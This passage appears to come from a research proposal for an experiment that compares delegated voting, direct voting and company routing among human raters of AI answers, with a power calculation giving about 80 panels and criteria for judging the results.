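- the largest share of the votes and the effective number of raters, both for each item and across all of a panel's items
- how often errors coincide, especially on items that the AI system got wrong
- the tilt towards longer or more confident replies, measured on pairs of equally correct answers that differ only in style.

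To test whether a tilt carries over to a trained model, they could train one reward model on the weighted verdicts and another on the same people's equally weighted judgments, then compare how the two score new pairs of this kind.

The number of panels matters more than the number of items, because one popular delegate can affect every verdict a panel gives. Suppose delegation and direct voting disagree on a quarter of items, as they did in the box experiment, and the true gain varies between panels with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Both figures are assumptions. With 40 items in each block, the variance of a panel's measured gain is 0.05² + 0.25/40, or 0.00875. For an 80 percent chance of detecting an average gain or loss of 3 points at the usual 5 percent significance level, the experiment needs

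panels = 7.84 × 0.00875 / 0.03² ≈ 76.

Rounding up to 80 panels gives 3,600 raters and 576,000 judgments. At 14 judgments an hour, that is about 40,000 hours of work, some 50 times the 800 hours Google DeepMind recruited for in its first experiment. If the gain varied by 10 points between panels, the study would need about 140 panels, so the researchers should first run around ten to measure the variation.

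A smaller study might also miss the most worrying cases, which are rare. Berinsky and colleagues saw one person gain control in only one of 32 instances. At that rate, 80 panels working in three subjects would produce seven or eight such cases, enough for a first estimate of how much a dominant delegate reduces accuracy.

Delegation would pass the test if it did better than routing by the company at the same cost and was either clearly more accurate than direct voting or about as accurate with much less work. If it beat direct voting but not routing, the company should choose the judges itself. If accuracy rose on average but fell sharply in the panels with a dominant delegate, the results from the capped block would show whether limiting a delegate's weight prevented the losses.
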